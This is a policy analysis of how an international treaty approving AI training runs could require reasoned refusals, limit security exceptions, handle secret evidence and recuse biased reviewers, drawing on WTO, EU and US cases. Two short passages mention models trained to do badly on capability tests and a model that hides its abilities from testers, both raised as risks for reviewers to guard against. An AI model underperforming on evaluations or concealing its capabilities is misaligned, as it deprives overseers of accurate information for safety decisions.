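Malaysia appealed and lost again in October 2001. The WTO Appellate Body's second report, also titled *United States* (2001), distinguished between requiring other countries to adopt essentially the same program and requiring a program of comparable effectiveness. The United States could require comparable effectiveness as long as it kept trying in good faith to negotiate an agreement on turtles.

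The case supports the view that procedural fairness need not weaken a safety rule, because the import ban stayed in place after the procedures were made fairer. But the litigation was slow. Almost three years passed between the first complaint and the new guidelines, and another two before the final ruling. The remedy was also incomplete. In 1998 the Appellate Body had criticized the absence of reasons for both approvals and refusals, but the 1999 guidelines require them only for refusals, so a country that failed would still struggle to learn why a similar country had passed.

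The United States had promised not to ban imports, so it needed an exception, and the conditions on that exception imposed a duty of fairness. But no state has promised to let foreign companies train AI models, so the drafters of an AI treaty would have to write the duty to give reasons into the approval rules themselves.

### Genetically modified crops: delay without a decision

If reviewers have to explain only their refusals, they can block applications without explanation by leaving them undecided. This happened with genetically modified crops in the European Union. Nobody could sell such a crop there without approval, and in June 1999 the approvals stopped, without any law or formal decision announcing it. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, five member governments, the European Commission or both prevented approvals through their acts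 and omissions.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the WTO in 2003. The absence of a decision gave the EU an immediate defense. The WTO's panel reports, *European Communities* (2006), record the EU's preliminary objection that the complaints did not identify a specific measure, so it could not prepare a meaningful answer. The University of Reading's *WTO News Item, 29 September 2006* (2006) reports that the EU also categorically denied that any moratorium existed.

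The panel found that a general moratorium had operated from June 1999 to August 2003, when the WTO established the panel, and that it had caused undue delay. The panel also found a breach of the same duty for 24 of the 27 individual products the complaining countries had listed, according to the US trade representative's summary, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. The panel understood undue delay as an unjustifiable loss of time, so the reasons for a delay mattered more than its length. It did not accept that the EU could hold up applications because the EU considered its existing legislation inadequate.

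Yet the other claims against the moratorium failed, including Canada's claim that the EU should have published it promptly. The panel treated the moratorium as a procedural decision to postpone final decisions, not as a food-safety measure, so the EU did not have to support it with a scientific risk assessment. The *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* from the Oakland Institute, an advocacy group, describes the EU as faulted merely for not applying its own rules properly. Six member states had meanwhile openly banned crops that the EU had already approved. The panel gave these bans more scientific scrutiny than the moratorium. It asked whether they rested on a risk assessment, and it found them unlawful.

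Delay also made the victory less useful. The Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that the WTO adopted the panel's findings in November 2006, more than seven years after approvals had stopped, and that the EU decided not to appeal. By then the EU had approved a relevant product, so the panel made no recommendation about the general moratorium.

MIRI's draft treaty of September 2025 would give an AI agency the same way out, because its staff can extend a review by giving notice that they need more time. Requiring each notice to list what the staff still have to check, and to explain why they could not check it sooner, would improve the draft. An appeal body could then compare the notices to see whether the review was making progress.

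### Approval procedures in two trade agreements

The duty that the EU broke comes from Annex C of the WTO's 1994 agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The annex applies to procedures for checking and approving products. In 2021, 67 WTO members, including the United States, China and the EU, agreed on similar rules for licensing service providers such as engineers, banks and telecommunications companies. The table compares what the two texts require of an authority that receives an application.

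| Situation | Food-safety agreement, Annex C (1994) | Services disciplines (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Publish the standard period, or tell the applicant the expected one on request | Give an indicative timeframe, as far as practicable |
| Incomplete application | Check promptly and describe all deficiencies precisely | Inform the applicant and, on request, identify what is missing, as far as practicable |
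| Delay | Explain it on request | Report the status of the application on request |
| Refusal | Send precise and complete results as soon as possible, so that the applicant can correct the problem | Give the reasons and any procedure for applying again, to the extent possible |

Annex C also limits requests for information to what is necessary, requires authorities to protect commercial secrets, and calls for a procedure to review complaints. If the applicant asks, the authority must process an incomplete application as far as it can. These provisions would deal with much of the obstruction possible under MIRI's drafts, such as repeated requests for unnecessary data.

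The services disciplines are weaker because an authority can often reply that an explanation was not possible or practicable, and a reviewer who wanted to hold back a rival country's company would use that excuse. Annex C is therefore the better model for an AI treaty, although its duty to explain delays should apply without a request.

Neither text, as it stands, would cover an international key, because Annex C concerns risks to health from food, pests and disease, and the services disciplines concern foreign companies that want to operate in a country's market. But the United States and China have both accepted that a licensing authority should normally explain a refusal, so it would be awkward for either to argue that the same duty is too burdensome when the applicant is an AI company.

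### The US review of new models in 2026

The United States does not license training runs, but in 2026 it began to influence when companies could release finished models. On June 2 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework that would let officials examine new models for up to thirty days before companies released them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the order's assurance that it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

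Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the directive as a halt to foreign use, but it ended all public access. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, so the models returned around the start of July.

OpenAI faced similar but milder restrictions on GPT-5.6. The company had planned an open launch for June 26 but, at the government's request, offered the model only to a small group of partners. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The government finished its framework in early August but declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on October 13.

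Officials may well have explained these decisions to the companies in private, but outsiders have no published criteria for judging them. The Center for American Progress, which is very critical of the administration, concedes that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate, given the model's hacking abilities. But the same administration was fighting Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation, so the order also looked like punishment, and outsiders could not tell whether the motive was safety or retaliation.

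In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release. De Mooy proposes that every review end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would have to justify each outcome in writing using published standards. They would also give the developer an account of the evidence and reasoning, with only narrow redactions for national security, and explain how to get any restriction lifted. The developer could then appeal to a different government authority.

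De Mooy rejects the objection that openness would reveal too much about dangerous capabilities, arguing that US export controls have managed this problem for decades. The government publishes thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer, and keeps its methods of assessment classified. This would work less well for AI. Key length is a single number that a company can look up, but officials often have to test a model to learn how well it can hack. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to do badly on them. A treaty could state which capabilities are of concern and what level is too dangerous, while reviewers kept the test questions secret.

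The proposal also requires that Congress or an inspector general be notified when the reviewers fail to report. An international agency would need an equivalent rule, because reviewers who wanted to hide their motives could otherwise leave out the explanation. The easiest sanction would be to let an appeal body treat an unexplained refusal as invalid and return it to the agency, while the training run stays on hold.

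### Two refusals of the same run

Suppose that a company wants to train a translation model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and that a treaty limits how many texts about making viruses more dangerous the training data may contain. The international agency could refuse in two sentences:

> The Agency has reviewed application 31. It has serious concerns about the safety of the proposed training run and does not approve it.

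It could also refuse like this:

> The Agency refuses application 31 under criterion 4, which allows at most 1 restricted virology text per 100,000 training documents. Staff drew 2 million documents at random from the training data. Two reviewers, working separately, identified the same 64 restricted texts, or 3.2 per 100,000. The Agency has no other objection to the run. The company may remove the restricted texts and resubmit the data. Staff will draw a new sample of the same size, and the Agency will approve the run if they find no more than 20 restricted texts. The Agency has applied criterion 4 to three other applications, each from a different state. It approved runs at 0.4 and 0.7 per 100,000 and refused one at 2.1.

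With the first letter, the company has to guess what was wrong. An appeal panel could do little more than ask the reviewers whether their concerns were really serious.

The second gives the company several ways to respond. It can clean the data or have someone recount the 64 texts. It could also argue that the sample was unlucky, but chance does not plausibly explain 64 restricted texts. If the data had been exactly at the limit, a sample of this size would contain about 20, give or take 4 or 5. If the company discovers that another state's developer passed with 3.5 per 100,000, the agency will have to explain the difference.

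The longer letter also protects honest reviewers. A Chinese official who refused an American run on these grounds could show that the decision was not retaliation for chip controls, because anyone repeating the count would get the same result.

Such letters have drawbacks. A developer who knows the exact limit has a reason to remove just enough material to pass, or to reword dangerous texts so that reviewers miss them. Drawing a fresh random sample helps with the first problem, and changing the search methods between reviews helps somewhat with the second.

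Some important risks cannot be quantified. Reviewers might worry that a new training method would produce a model that hides its abilities from testers, but be unable to estimate how likely this is. An adequate letter would explain why the method raises this worry and what evidence would settle it, such as specified tests on a smaller run with the same method. Reviewers who cannot name any evidence that would change their minds may still be right, but they are asking the applicant state to accept a permanent ban on the method and should say so.

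### Plausible reasons for a political refusal

A clever rival could write a longer letter giving reasons as easily as an honest reviewer could. How much this weakens the duty depends on what the rival writes.

The rival could invent the facts. If the reviewers found 12 restricted texts and reported 64, a recount would expose the lie only if the company or a neutral expert could see the sample. Written reasons therefore offer little protection against lying unless someone outside the agency can check the evidence.

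A rival takes less risk by exaggerating a small but real fault. The company can correct it, but the rival has gained time and can then find another. If each review takes 30 days and each correction 14, four objections raised one after another delay the run by 176 days. If the reviewers had to raise all four in the first letter and the company could correct them together, the delay would be 44 days. A treaty could therefore bar later objections unless they concern something the reviewers could not have noticed earlier. This rule carries some risk to safety, because a careless reviewer might miss a serious danger the first time. A sensible treaty would allow late objections when the danger is grave, and require the reviewers to explain why they didn't raise them earlier.

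A more sophisticated rival would support a strict rule that applies to everyone but mainly hurts one country. If only American companies used a certain training method, Chinese reviewers could demand costly safeguards for it and truthfully say they made no exceptions. The shrimp case offers a partial answer. The United States had applied a uniform rule, but the WTO Appellate Body still found discrimination because officials had not considered whether the rule suited conditions in other countries. By analogy, an American company could propose another safeguard, and the reviewers would have to explain why it was less effective than the one they demanded.

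The 2001 panel also considered who gained from the import ban. According to the WTO report, it noted that American fishermen had to use turtle excluder devices themselves and stood to make little money from the ban. An appeal body could likewise ask who would gain from a Chinese objection. The objection would be more believable if Chinese companies bore similar costs.

A refusal letter is hardest to challenge when it relies on judgment. Reviewers might write that they are not confident the developer could control the finished model. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so honest experts could write the same sentence about almost any large training run. An appeal panel that read only this letter could not tell whether the reviewers were cautious or hostile. The duty to give reasons would then have achieved little beyond putting on record a standard that the reviewers should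 also apply to their own country's companies.

That record is useful only if there are enough decisions to compare. The Appellate Body could doubt the American explanations because it knew how the United States had treated dozens of exporting countries. If a treaty covered only the few largest training runs each year, a rival could make vague objections for a long time before a pattern appeared. MIRI's drafts also require approval for much smaller runs. That would probably produce many more applications, making it easier to identify a reviewer who was strict only with one country's companies.

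## National security claims and secret evidence

A government that refuses to approve a rival's training run can use national security in two ways to avoid explaining itself. It may claim that a security exception frees it from the rules, so nobody may ask whether the refusal was justified. Or it may accept the rules but claim that its evidence is too secret to show. Most of the law on security exceptions comes from trade disputes, while the law on secret evidence comes mainly from cases about sanctions and foreign investment.

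### Article XXI of the GATT

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is its security exception. Paragraph (b) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", provided that the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

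An exception is self-judging if the state invoking it decides for itself whether its conditions are met. The words "which it considers" make at least part of Article XXI(b) self-judging, but governments disagreed for decades about how much. No WTO panel ruled on the question until 2019.

From January 2016, Russia made road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus, and from July it banned the transit of many goods. Ukraine complained that this broke the GATT's rules on freedom of transit. Russia answered that an emergency had existed since 2014 and that the panel had no power to review that claim. The United States, which took part as a third party, also argued that the matter was not for judges to decide.

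The panel rejected both arguments. In its report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), it reasoned that the three headings exist to limit a member's discretion, and would limit nothing if each member decided for itself whether they applied. The drafting history from 1947 supported this reading. The negotiators had wanted to leave governments some latitude about their security needs, but to restrict the circumstances in which they could use it. The panel therefore divided the questions as follows.

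| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel |
| Did the state act during it? | The panel |
| What are the state's essential security interests? | The state, in good faith and with enough detail to be credible |
| Could the action protect those interests? | The panel, which asks only whether the connection is implausible |
| Was the action necessary? | The state |

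The panel defines an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes count only if they raise military or public-order concerns. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely a state must explain which interests it is protecting.

Russia won, although it explained very little. It asked the panel to consider a "hypothetical" case of unrest across a member's border, which its representative said was a way to avoid introducing information Russia could not disclose. The representative then pointed to a passage in one of Ukraine's own reports to the WTO that mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel called Russia's account "minimally satisfactory". It could be lenient because the UN General Assembly had already recognized the armed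 conflict and everyone knew which emergency Russia meant.

Ukraine also argued that Russia imposed the 2016 restrictions in retaliation for Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that Russia had acted in direct response to the agreement but considered this only part of the explanation, because Ukraine's turn toward the EU was closely connected to the wider crisis. It did not ask whether Russia would have imposed the restrictions for security reasons alone. A denial of training approval is political if security reasons alone would not have led to it, so an appeal body that used the panel's 2019 test would miss most cases of mixed motives.

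### The rulings of 2020 and 2022

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia broke off all diplomatic and economic relations with Qatar. Qatar later complained to the WTO that a pirate broadcaster called beoutQ was stealing programs from the Qatari company beIN, that Saudi measures kept beIN from hiring local lawyers to sue, and that the Saudi authorities had failed to prosecute the pirates. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property has a security exception with the same wording as Article XXI. In June 2020 the WTO panel applied the 2019 test and found an emergency, mainly because cutting all ties with another state is so exceptional.

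The panel accepted that obstructing beIN's lawsuits could plausibly serve a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. But Saudi prosecutors could have charged the pirates without dealing with any Qatari, so the exception did not cover the failure to prosecute. The Saudi Gazette (2020) presented the result as a victory for the kingdom's security defense, with a single adverse finding on criminal proceedings. Of the WTO rulings described here, this is the only one in which a claim failed the plausibility requirement. The panel did not inquire into Saudi motives, because it only had to compare the action with the reason given for it.

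The United States lost five cases on the exception in December 2022. Four concerned the steel and aluminum tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2018 on the ground that imports threatened national security. According to Kobayashi's *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, the panel in China's case required an emergency at least comparable to war in gravity. The fifth case concerned a rule requiring goods made in Hong Kong to carry a label naming China as their origin. That panel defined an emergency as a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations, put the burden of proof on the state invoking the exception, and concluded that the United States had not shown such an emergency (WTO, 2022).

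The Hong Kong panel also said that it would examine how badly relations had deteriorated, but not what had caused this or whether the allegations behind it were true. This spared trade experts from judging China's conduct in Hong Kong. However, it gives governments an incentive to escalate, because a state that closes its borders over a grievance has a better claim to an emergency than one that responds with a label on imports.

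None of these losses changed American policy. AIST's *WTO Rejects Section 232 Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* reports that the Biden administration said it would not lift the tariffs, and Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China* quotes a US spokesperson saying the same about the labels. Both disputes have stalled at the Appellate Body. The Office of the US Trade Representative's page *Origin Marking Requirement* still lists the Hong Kong case as pending.

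### The American view

The United States reads "which it considers" as covering the whole of Article XXI(b), including the three headings. In March 2026, just before a meeting of trade ministers in Cameroon, it asked WTO members to adopt this reading as a binding interpretation, in USTR's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). A panel would then only record that a member had invoked the exception. IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) reproduces the US argument that litigation over essential security is futile because no ruling will change a government's mind about what it needs. The aftermath of the 2022 cases supports this argument, although that evidence comes from the United States' own conduct. The ministers agreed on relatively little in Cameroon, according to Policy Interns' *Wishing to Overhaul American-Led WTO Reform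 Post MC14* (2026).

An earlier American paper, from December 2024, is more useful for AI. It also rejected any review of security claims, but it pointed to another remedy already in WTO law, the non-violation complaint. In such a complaint, a state argues that another state's action, whether or not it broke a rule, took away benefits the complaining state had reason to expect, and it seeks something in return. A question raised on the IELP Blog is whether the Trump administration still supports this remedy.

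An AI treaty could let a state refuse a rival's training run on security grounds without proving its claim, provided it gave up a run of similar size itself. This would penalize political refusals even if nobody could prove a bad motive. The drawback is that it would penalize honest refusals equally, so a reviewer who had found a real danger might keep quiet to protect a run at home.

### A treaty that is entirely about security

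The limits in Article XXI work because most trade has nothing to do with security. A panel can recognize a tariff on steel as an ordinary economic measure. But almost every application under an AI treaty would raise a security question, so the same limits would restrict security claims much less.

The heading for nuclear materials requires no emergency, only that the action relates to such materials. If drafters copied it for "advanced AI", it would cover every application the treaty governs. An emergency requirement would exclude more applications, but for reasons unrelated to how dangerous a particular training run is. Relations between the United States and China might often amount to "heightened tension" under the 2019 definition, but they would not be near breakdown under the 2022 definition while the two presidents visit each other and their officials discuss AI.

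The plausibility requirement would not stop a state from refusing approvals in order to hold back a competitor in AI. The 2019 panel's clearest example of bad faith was a state that relabels its trade interests as essential security interests. A state trying to hold back a competitor would not need to relabel anything, because it may sincerely regard its lead in AI as essential to its security. American officials have described their country's lead in advanced chips this way. Refusing every application from the competitor would plausibly protect the lead, so the political aim would itself satisfy the exception.

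A government could also invoke the exception for its own company, declaring a training run essential to national security and letting it start without international approval. If the exception were fully self-judging, each state could block the other's runs and exempt its own, and the treaty would have no effect. The United States might therefore accept limits in an AI treaty that it rejects in trade law. At the WTO it mainly wants freedom to restrict imports, but here the same freedom would let China exempt its developers from the rules.

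The safest course is to leave a general security exception out of the approval rules and list the specific security dangers that justify a refusal, such as weak protection against theft. A state that finds the result intolerable could still withdraw from the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if it states the extraordinary events that made withdrawal necessary. Withdrawal is public and the state loses the treaty's benefits, so it is a poor way to stop a single competitor.

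Governments would still insist on a right to keep secrets, like the one in Article XXI(a). An appeal panel would then sometimes have to review a refusal without seeing the evidence for it.

### Kadi and the UN sanctions list

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Al-Qaida. The European Union froze his assets, as the Security Council required of every member state. Nobody showed him any evidence, and the UN offered him no court or independent reviewer. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze against him, but left it in place for up to three months so the EU could correct its procedure. The judges held that EU institutions must respect the right to a defense and to effective review even when they carry out Security Council decisions.

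The European Commission then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, received his comments and froze his assets again. In July 2013 the court ruled for Kadi a second time. The Commission did not have to give him all the evidence, but the reasons had to be specific enough for him to answer. If he disputed them, the Commission had to prove at least one reason that was enough by itself to justify the freeze. The judges could read secret material that he was not allowed to see, but they had to consider how far withholding it had harmed his defense. If the Commission kept that material from the judges too, they would decide on the disclosed material alone.

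One reason, the allegation that companies in Albania had passed money to extremists, failed because it named no companies, dates or extremists. The other reasons were detailed enough, but Kadi had replied to them and the Commission produced no evidence to support them.

By the time of the second judgment, the UN had removed Kadi from its list after a review by the Ombudsperson, an office the Security Council had created in December 2009, partly because of his case. When a listed person petitions the Ombudsperson, the Ombudsperson spends about four months collecting information from governments and another two in discussion with the petitioner, then reports to the committee on whether the listing now has a reasonable and credible basis. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep the listing or one of them refers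 the case to the Security Council. The government that proposed the listing therefore can't preserve it simply by objecting, whereas a council member could preserve a refusal that way under MIRI's November agreement.

According to UN (2024), the committee had decided 102 petitions in this way, granting 71 (about 70%) and denying 31. The removals covered 66 individuals and 28 entities. The committee removed another entry in June 2025 (UN, 2025). The 70% rate does not measure how much of the list was wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to petition, and some of those removed may once have had the alleged links but had since broken them.

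The Ombudsperson cannot compel any government to share intelligence and depends on voluntary arrangements with each one. Petitioners learn only what those governments allow. The system works reasonably well partly because governments lose little when the committee removes a name. They would be much more reluctant to share secrets in a dispute over a competitor's most advanced AI model.

### Ralls and the Oregon wind farms

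The Ralls Corporation, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four small companies in March 2012 to develop wind farms in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign purchases, decided that the deal threatened national security. In September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls had met with the committee's officials and answered their questions, but they never told it what evidence worried them.

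Ralls sued, and the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that would later rule against Anthropic, decided in Ralls's favor. In *Ralls Corp. v. Comm. on Foreign Inv. in the U.S.* (2014), the judges held that the government must tell a company what it intends to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the President decides. The meetings had not been enough, because Ralls could not address concerns it did not know about. The judges required this even though they were unsure a reply would have changed the President's mind. They did not require the government to disclose classified evidence, and they declined to review the judgment that the purchase was dangerous.

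In November 2014 CFIUS gave Ralls 3,487 pages, according to vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. Under the lower court's order, Ralls could then reply in writing, and the committee would send the President a new recommendation. The parties settled in 2015.

The number of pages suggests that governments could disclose much more of a security file than they usually do. But under the ruling, a government that relies only on classified evidence does not have to show the company any of it, and the same government decides what to classify. The second Kadi judgment closes this gap by excluding evidence that nobody outside the government has seen. An AI treaty would need this stricter rule, because a rival state could otherwise classify its whole file.

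### Four ways to review secret evidence

Both sides in a dispute over a training run would have secrets. The state that refused approval may need to protect a spy or a tapped phone line. The developer needs to protect its training methods and its model weights, the parameters that would let anyone with a copy run the model. The table compares four ways to review evidence without making it public.

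| Method | What the applicant learns | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted summary | The allegation, often with rough dates and places | An intelligence source, if few people knew a detail in the summary |
| Security-cleared advocate | The summary only, although the advocate sees the full evidence | A source, through the advocate's questions to the applicant |
| Closed session without the applicant | The result and whatever reasons the panel can release | Sources, or training methods in the file, through panelists and their staff |
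| Inspection on site | What the inspectors tested and found | Training methods and security arrangements, and weights if inspectors can copy files |

Britain has used security-cleared advocates since 1997, first in deportation cases. The advocate represents the affected person's interests and can challenge the secret evidence, but normally may not discuss the case with that person after seeing it. An advocate may notice that two reports contradict each other, but will often miss an innocent explanation that only the client could give. In a 2009 case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, Britain's highest court ruled that the person must still be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. The person therefore needs a summary even when they have an advocate.

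Rival states would have difficulty agreeing on who grants the clearance. The United States would clear only lawyers it trusted, and a Chinese company would hardly trust them to defend it. Both might accept a lawyer from a neutral country for moderately sensitive material. But a government would probably refuse to show material from its best sources to anyone from outside its closest allies. Closed sessions have the same problem, because a government may also distrust panelists from certain countries.

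On-site inspection is the best way to protect model weights. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and inspectors who have to leave their phones and drives at the door cannot carry that away. Training methods are harder to protect, since an inspector could memorize a valuable one in a few minutes. US courts face a similar problem in software patent cases, where they often let the other side's experts read the source code only on a computer with no network connection and limit how many pages the experts may print. The refusing state could likewise keep its intelligence at home and let a neutral examiner read it in a secure room.

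### A refusal based on intercepted calls

Suppose a Chinese company applies to train a new model, and the United States refuses because American intelligence has recorded phone calls in which criminals say they copied the weights of the company's previous model. The Americans argue that if the company could not protect that model, thieves will take the new one too. They won't release the recordings, because the criminals and the Chinese government would learn which phones American intelligence can listen to.

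A summary might disclose only that unauthorized people had obtained the weights of an earlier model. The company could not answer that any better than Kadi could answer the allegation about Albania. Suppose the stolen file was 0.7 terabytes and the company's servers send out 50 terabytes a day. If the summary placed the theft within a three-month period, the file would be about 0.016% of the traffic the company had to search. If it gave the exact day, the file would be 1.4%, and the company might well find the transfer or show that it never happened. But if the criminals mentioned the day in only one call, they could work out from the summary which call the Americans had heard.

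A cleared advocate could do better with the recordings if the advocate questioned the company thoroughly before hearing them. Several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. If this company had done so, the callers may have been boasting about a freely available file. They may also have been trying to sell a fake.

The evidence would be stronger if American agents had obtained a copy of the file. A neutral examiner could take it to the company's offices and compare it with the original on a computer with no network connection. If the examiner compared 10,000 parameters at matching positions, the correlation would be 1 for a direct copy and usually within about 0.02 of zero for unrelated models. The company would learn only that the files matched, and the Americans would learn nothing new about the original. Thieves could defeat this comparison by rearranging the parameters,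 so the examiner might need more elaborate methods.

A match would prove that someone took the weights, but not who did. American agents might have stolen them, and a hostile state could in principle steal a competitor's model and then cite the theft as a reason to refuse approval for the competitor's next one. Only the recordings could show that somebody else was responsible, so a neutral person would still have to hear them.

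The application depends on whether the company can protect the new model, so the reviewers don't need to settle what happened to the old one. Inspectors can test the company's defenses without revealing how the Americans learned of the theft. If they find a weakness, the United States can base its refusal on that, and the company can repair it and apply again. If they find none, the recordings still deserve some weight, because the thieves may have used a route that the inspectors missed. The reviewers could then require a safeguard that works against unknown routes, such as equipment that limits all data leaving the data center to 100 kilobytes per second. At that rate, copying 671 gigabytes would take about 78 days.

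A treaty could therefore let a state use secret evidence to demand an inspection or stricter security, but let it block a training run indefinitely only if a neutral examiner has seen the evidence. This would sometimes mean ignoring a true warning because a government withheld its evidence to protect a source. That risk is acceptable when the warning is about theft, because stricter security reduces the danger whether or not the warning is true.

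It is harder to accept when the secret evidence concerns intentions. If the intercepted calls suggested that the company planned to give the finished model to a military laboratory for weapons research, inspecting the data center could not confirm or refute that plan. A panel that had not heard the calls would have to trust a competitor's account of them or let the training run go ahead.

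## Recusal of reviewers from competitor states

Recusal is the exclusion of a person or state from a decision because of an interest in its outcome. Under a two-key system, it could apply to the staff who examine training runs, the governments that vote on a council, and the adjudicators who hear appeals. When a staff reviewer or adjudicator is recused, a colleague can take over the review or appeal. A government on a council usually has no substitute, so its recusal reduces the number of votes. A recused state may lose only its vote, or also its place in the discussion and its access to the applicant's code.

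Nationality, money and government instructions can each bias a reviewer, and they call for different rules. Nationality is easy to check but only a rough guide to bias. A Chinese citizen who has worked at an American university for fifteen years may have no wish to hold American companies back. Money can bias reviewers of any nationality, including an American who owns shares in one US developer and reviews an application from another. Instructions are the most direct threat, because a reviewer who takes orders from a ministry will carry out its policy whatever the evidence shows.

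The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* includes a nationality bar, requires panelists to serve as individuals, and forbids governments to instruct them. Separate Rules of Conduct require panelists to disclose interests that could cast doubt on their impartiality. According to a University of Oslo glossary, these rules also cover outside experts and WTO staff, which matters because staff often do much of the work behind a decision.

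An AI agency that borrowed its reviewers from governments would find it hard to stop those governments from instructing them. An official on a two-year loan from a Chinese or American ministry would depend on that ministry for their next promotion. The agency could instead hire reviewers on long contracts and bar them from government jobs for some time afterward, but fewer of them would then have recent experience in a fast-moving field.

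### Tanners at the customs desk

In one WTO case, competitors attended an official check but had no vote. Argentine tanneries buy raw cowhides to make leather, and they pay less when fewer hides leave the country. In the 1990s, Argentina let tanning industry representatives attend while customs officers cleared hides for export. The government said the tanners helped officers recognize types of hide, so that exporters could not misdescribe them to avoid duties. The European Communities complained, and a WTO panel issued its report, *Argentina – Hides and Leather*, in December 2000.

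The Europeans first argued that the tanners' presence was a hidden restriction on exports, but lost because they could not prove that the tanners were the reason so few hides left the country. They won on a second claim, that Argentina had failed to administer its customs rules reasonably and impartially. The tanners had no legal role in the sale and a commercial interest opposed to the exporters', yet they could learn confidential details of the exporters' business. The panel found that this created an inherent danger of biased treatment, and it did not require proof that any officer had favored the tanners. It accepted that adequate safeguards could have solved the problem, but Argentina had none.

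By the same reasoning, taking away a rival state's vote on a training run would not be enough if its officials could still read the code. But Argentina's explanation had some merit, since tanners know hides. Engineers from a competing AI laboratory may likewise be the people most likely to notice a false declaration.

### Exclusion, balance and objection

The WTO guards against partiality mainly by excluding panelists based on citizenship. Citizens of the disputing states, and of governments that formally join the case as third parties, may not sit on the panel unless the disputing states agree. If the European Union is involved, the bar covers citizens of all its member states. In disputes between investors and states, the World Bank's arbitration center, ICSID, requires a majority of arbitrators to come from countries other than the investor's and the state in the dispute, unless the two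 sides agree on every arbitrator. On a tribunal of three, neither side may appoint someone of either nationality without the other's consent.

The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes both the accusing and the accused state from decisions on whether to block a challenge inspection. A government that suspects another of cheating can demand such an inspection, and the convention's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to block it. Blocking takes three quarters of all members, or 31 votes, so if both states sit on the council, opponents need 31 of the other 39 votes. The exclusion therefore makes an inspection harder to block, and the inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rule was not used in that period.

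The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, balances judges from the opposing sides. A judge whose own country is a party may stay on the bench of fifteen, and a party with no judge of its nationality may choose an extra one, a judge ad hoc, for the case. The two judges' votes can then offset each other, leaving the decision to the rest of the bench. This doesn't work for the paired inspectors in MIRI's November agreement, because both must sign, so one's approval cannot offset the other's refusal. Pairing is more useful for establishing facts. If both inspectors count the same number of dangerous texts in the training data, neither government can easily dispute the figure.

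A right to object to inspectors lets the inspected state choose whom to keep out. Under its agreement with the IAEA, Iran may reject individual inspectors without showing that they are biased, and the agency must then propose others. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors at once. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said they made up about a third of the core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran, and called the step disproportionate and unprecedented. Iran's foreign ministry presented it as a response to political pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Germany on the agency's board.

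Some objections have a basis. In 1997 Iraq expelled the Americans on a UN weapons inspection team and accused them of spying, and the UN pulled out most of its other inspectors in protest. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits the harm that objections to inspectors can do. A state may strike inspectors from the general list in advance, but once it has notice of an inspection, it may not remove anyone from the team. If rejections leave too few inspectors, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council. An AI treaty could also cap the number of rejections, as US federal courts do in civil trials, where each side may normally dismiss three potential jurors without giving a reason. The cap would have to be low, because if only four of an agency's twenty reviewers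 understood a new training method, three rejections could leave only one of them to review it.

### How judges vote on their own countries

The best evidence on whether nationality matters comes from the ICJ. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) tested statistically whether judges' votes from 1946 to 2004 depended on their ties to the two states in a case. Judges voted for their own country about 90% of the time. When their country was not involved, they tended to favor the party whose wealth was closer to their own country's. There was weaker evidence that they favored countries with similar political systems, and weaker still for a shared language or religion. Military alliances seemed to matter little.

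In cases from 2005 to 2016, judges again favored their home or appointing states, and also states that shared a majority language with their own. In *Decision Making on the World Court*, Dyevre (2025) used the court's nonunanimous votes up to January 2023 to place each judge on a scale, then compared the results with a similar scale for governments based on UN General Assembly votes. The judges divided along much the same lines as their governments. This suggests that political alignment matters more than the earlier result on alliances implied, so excluding only the two parties' citizens would leave some bias.

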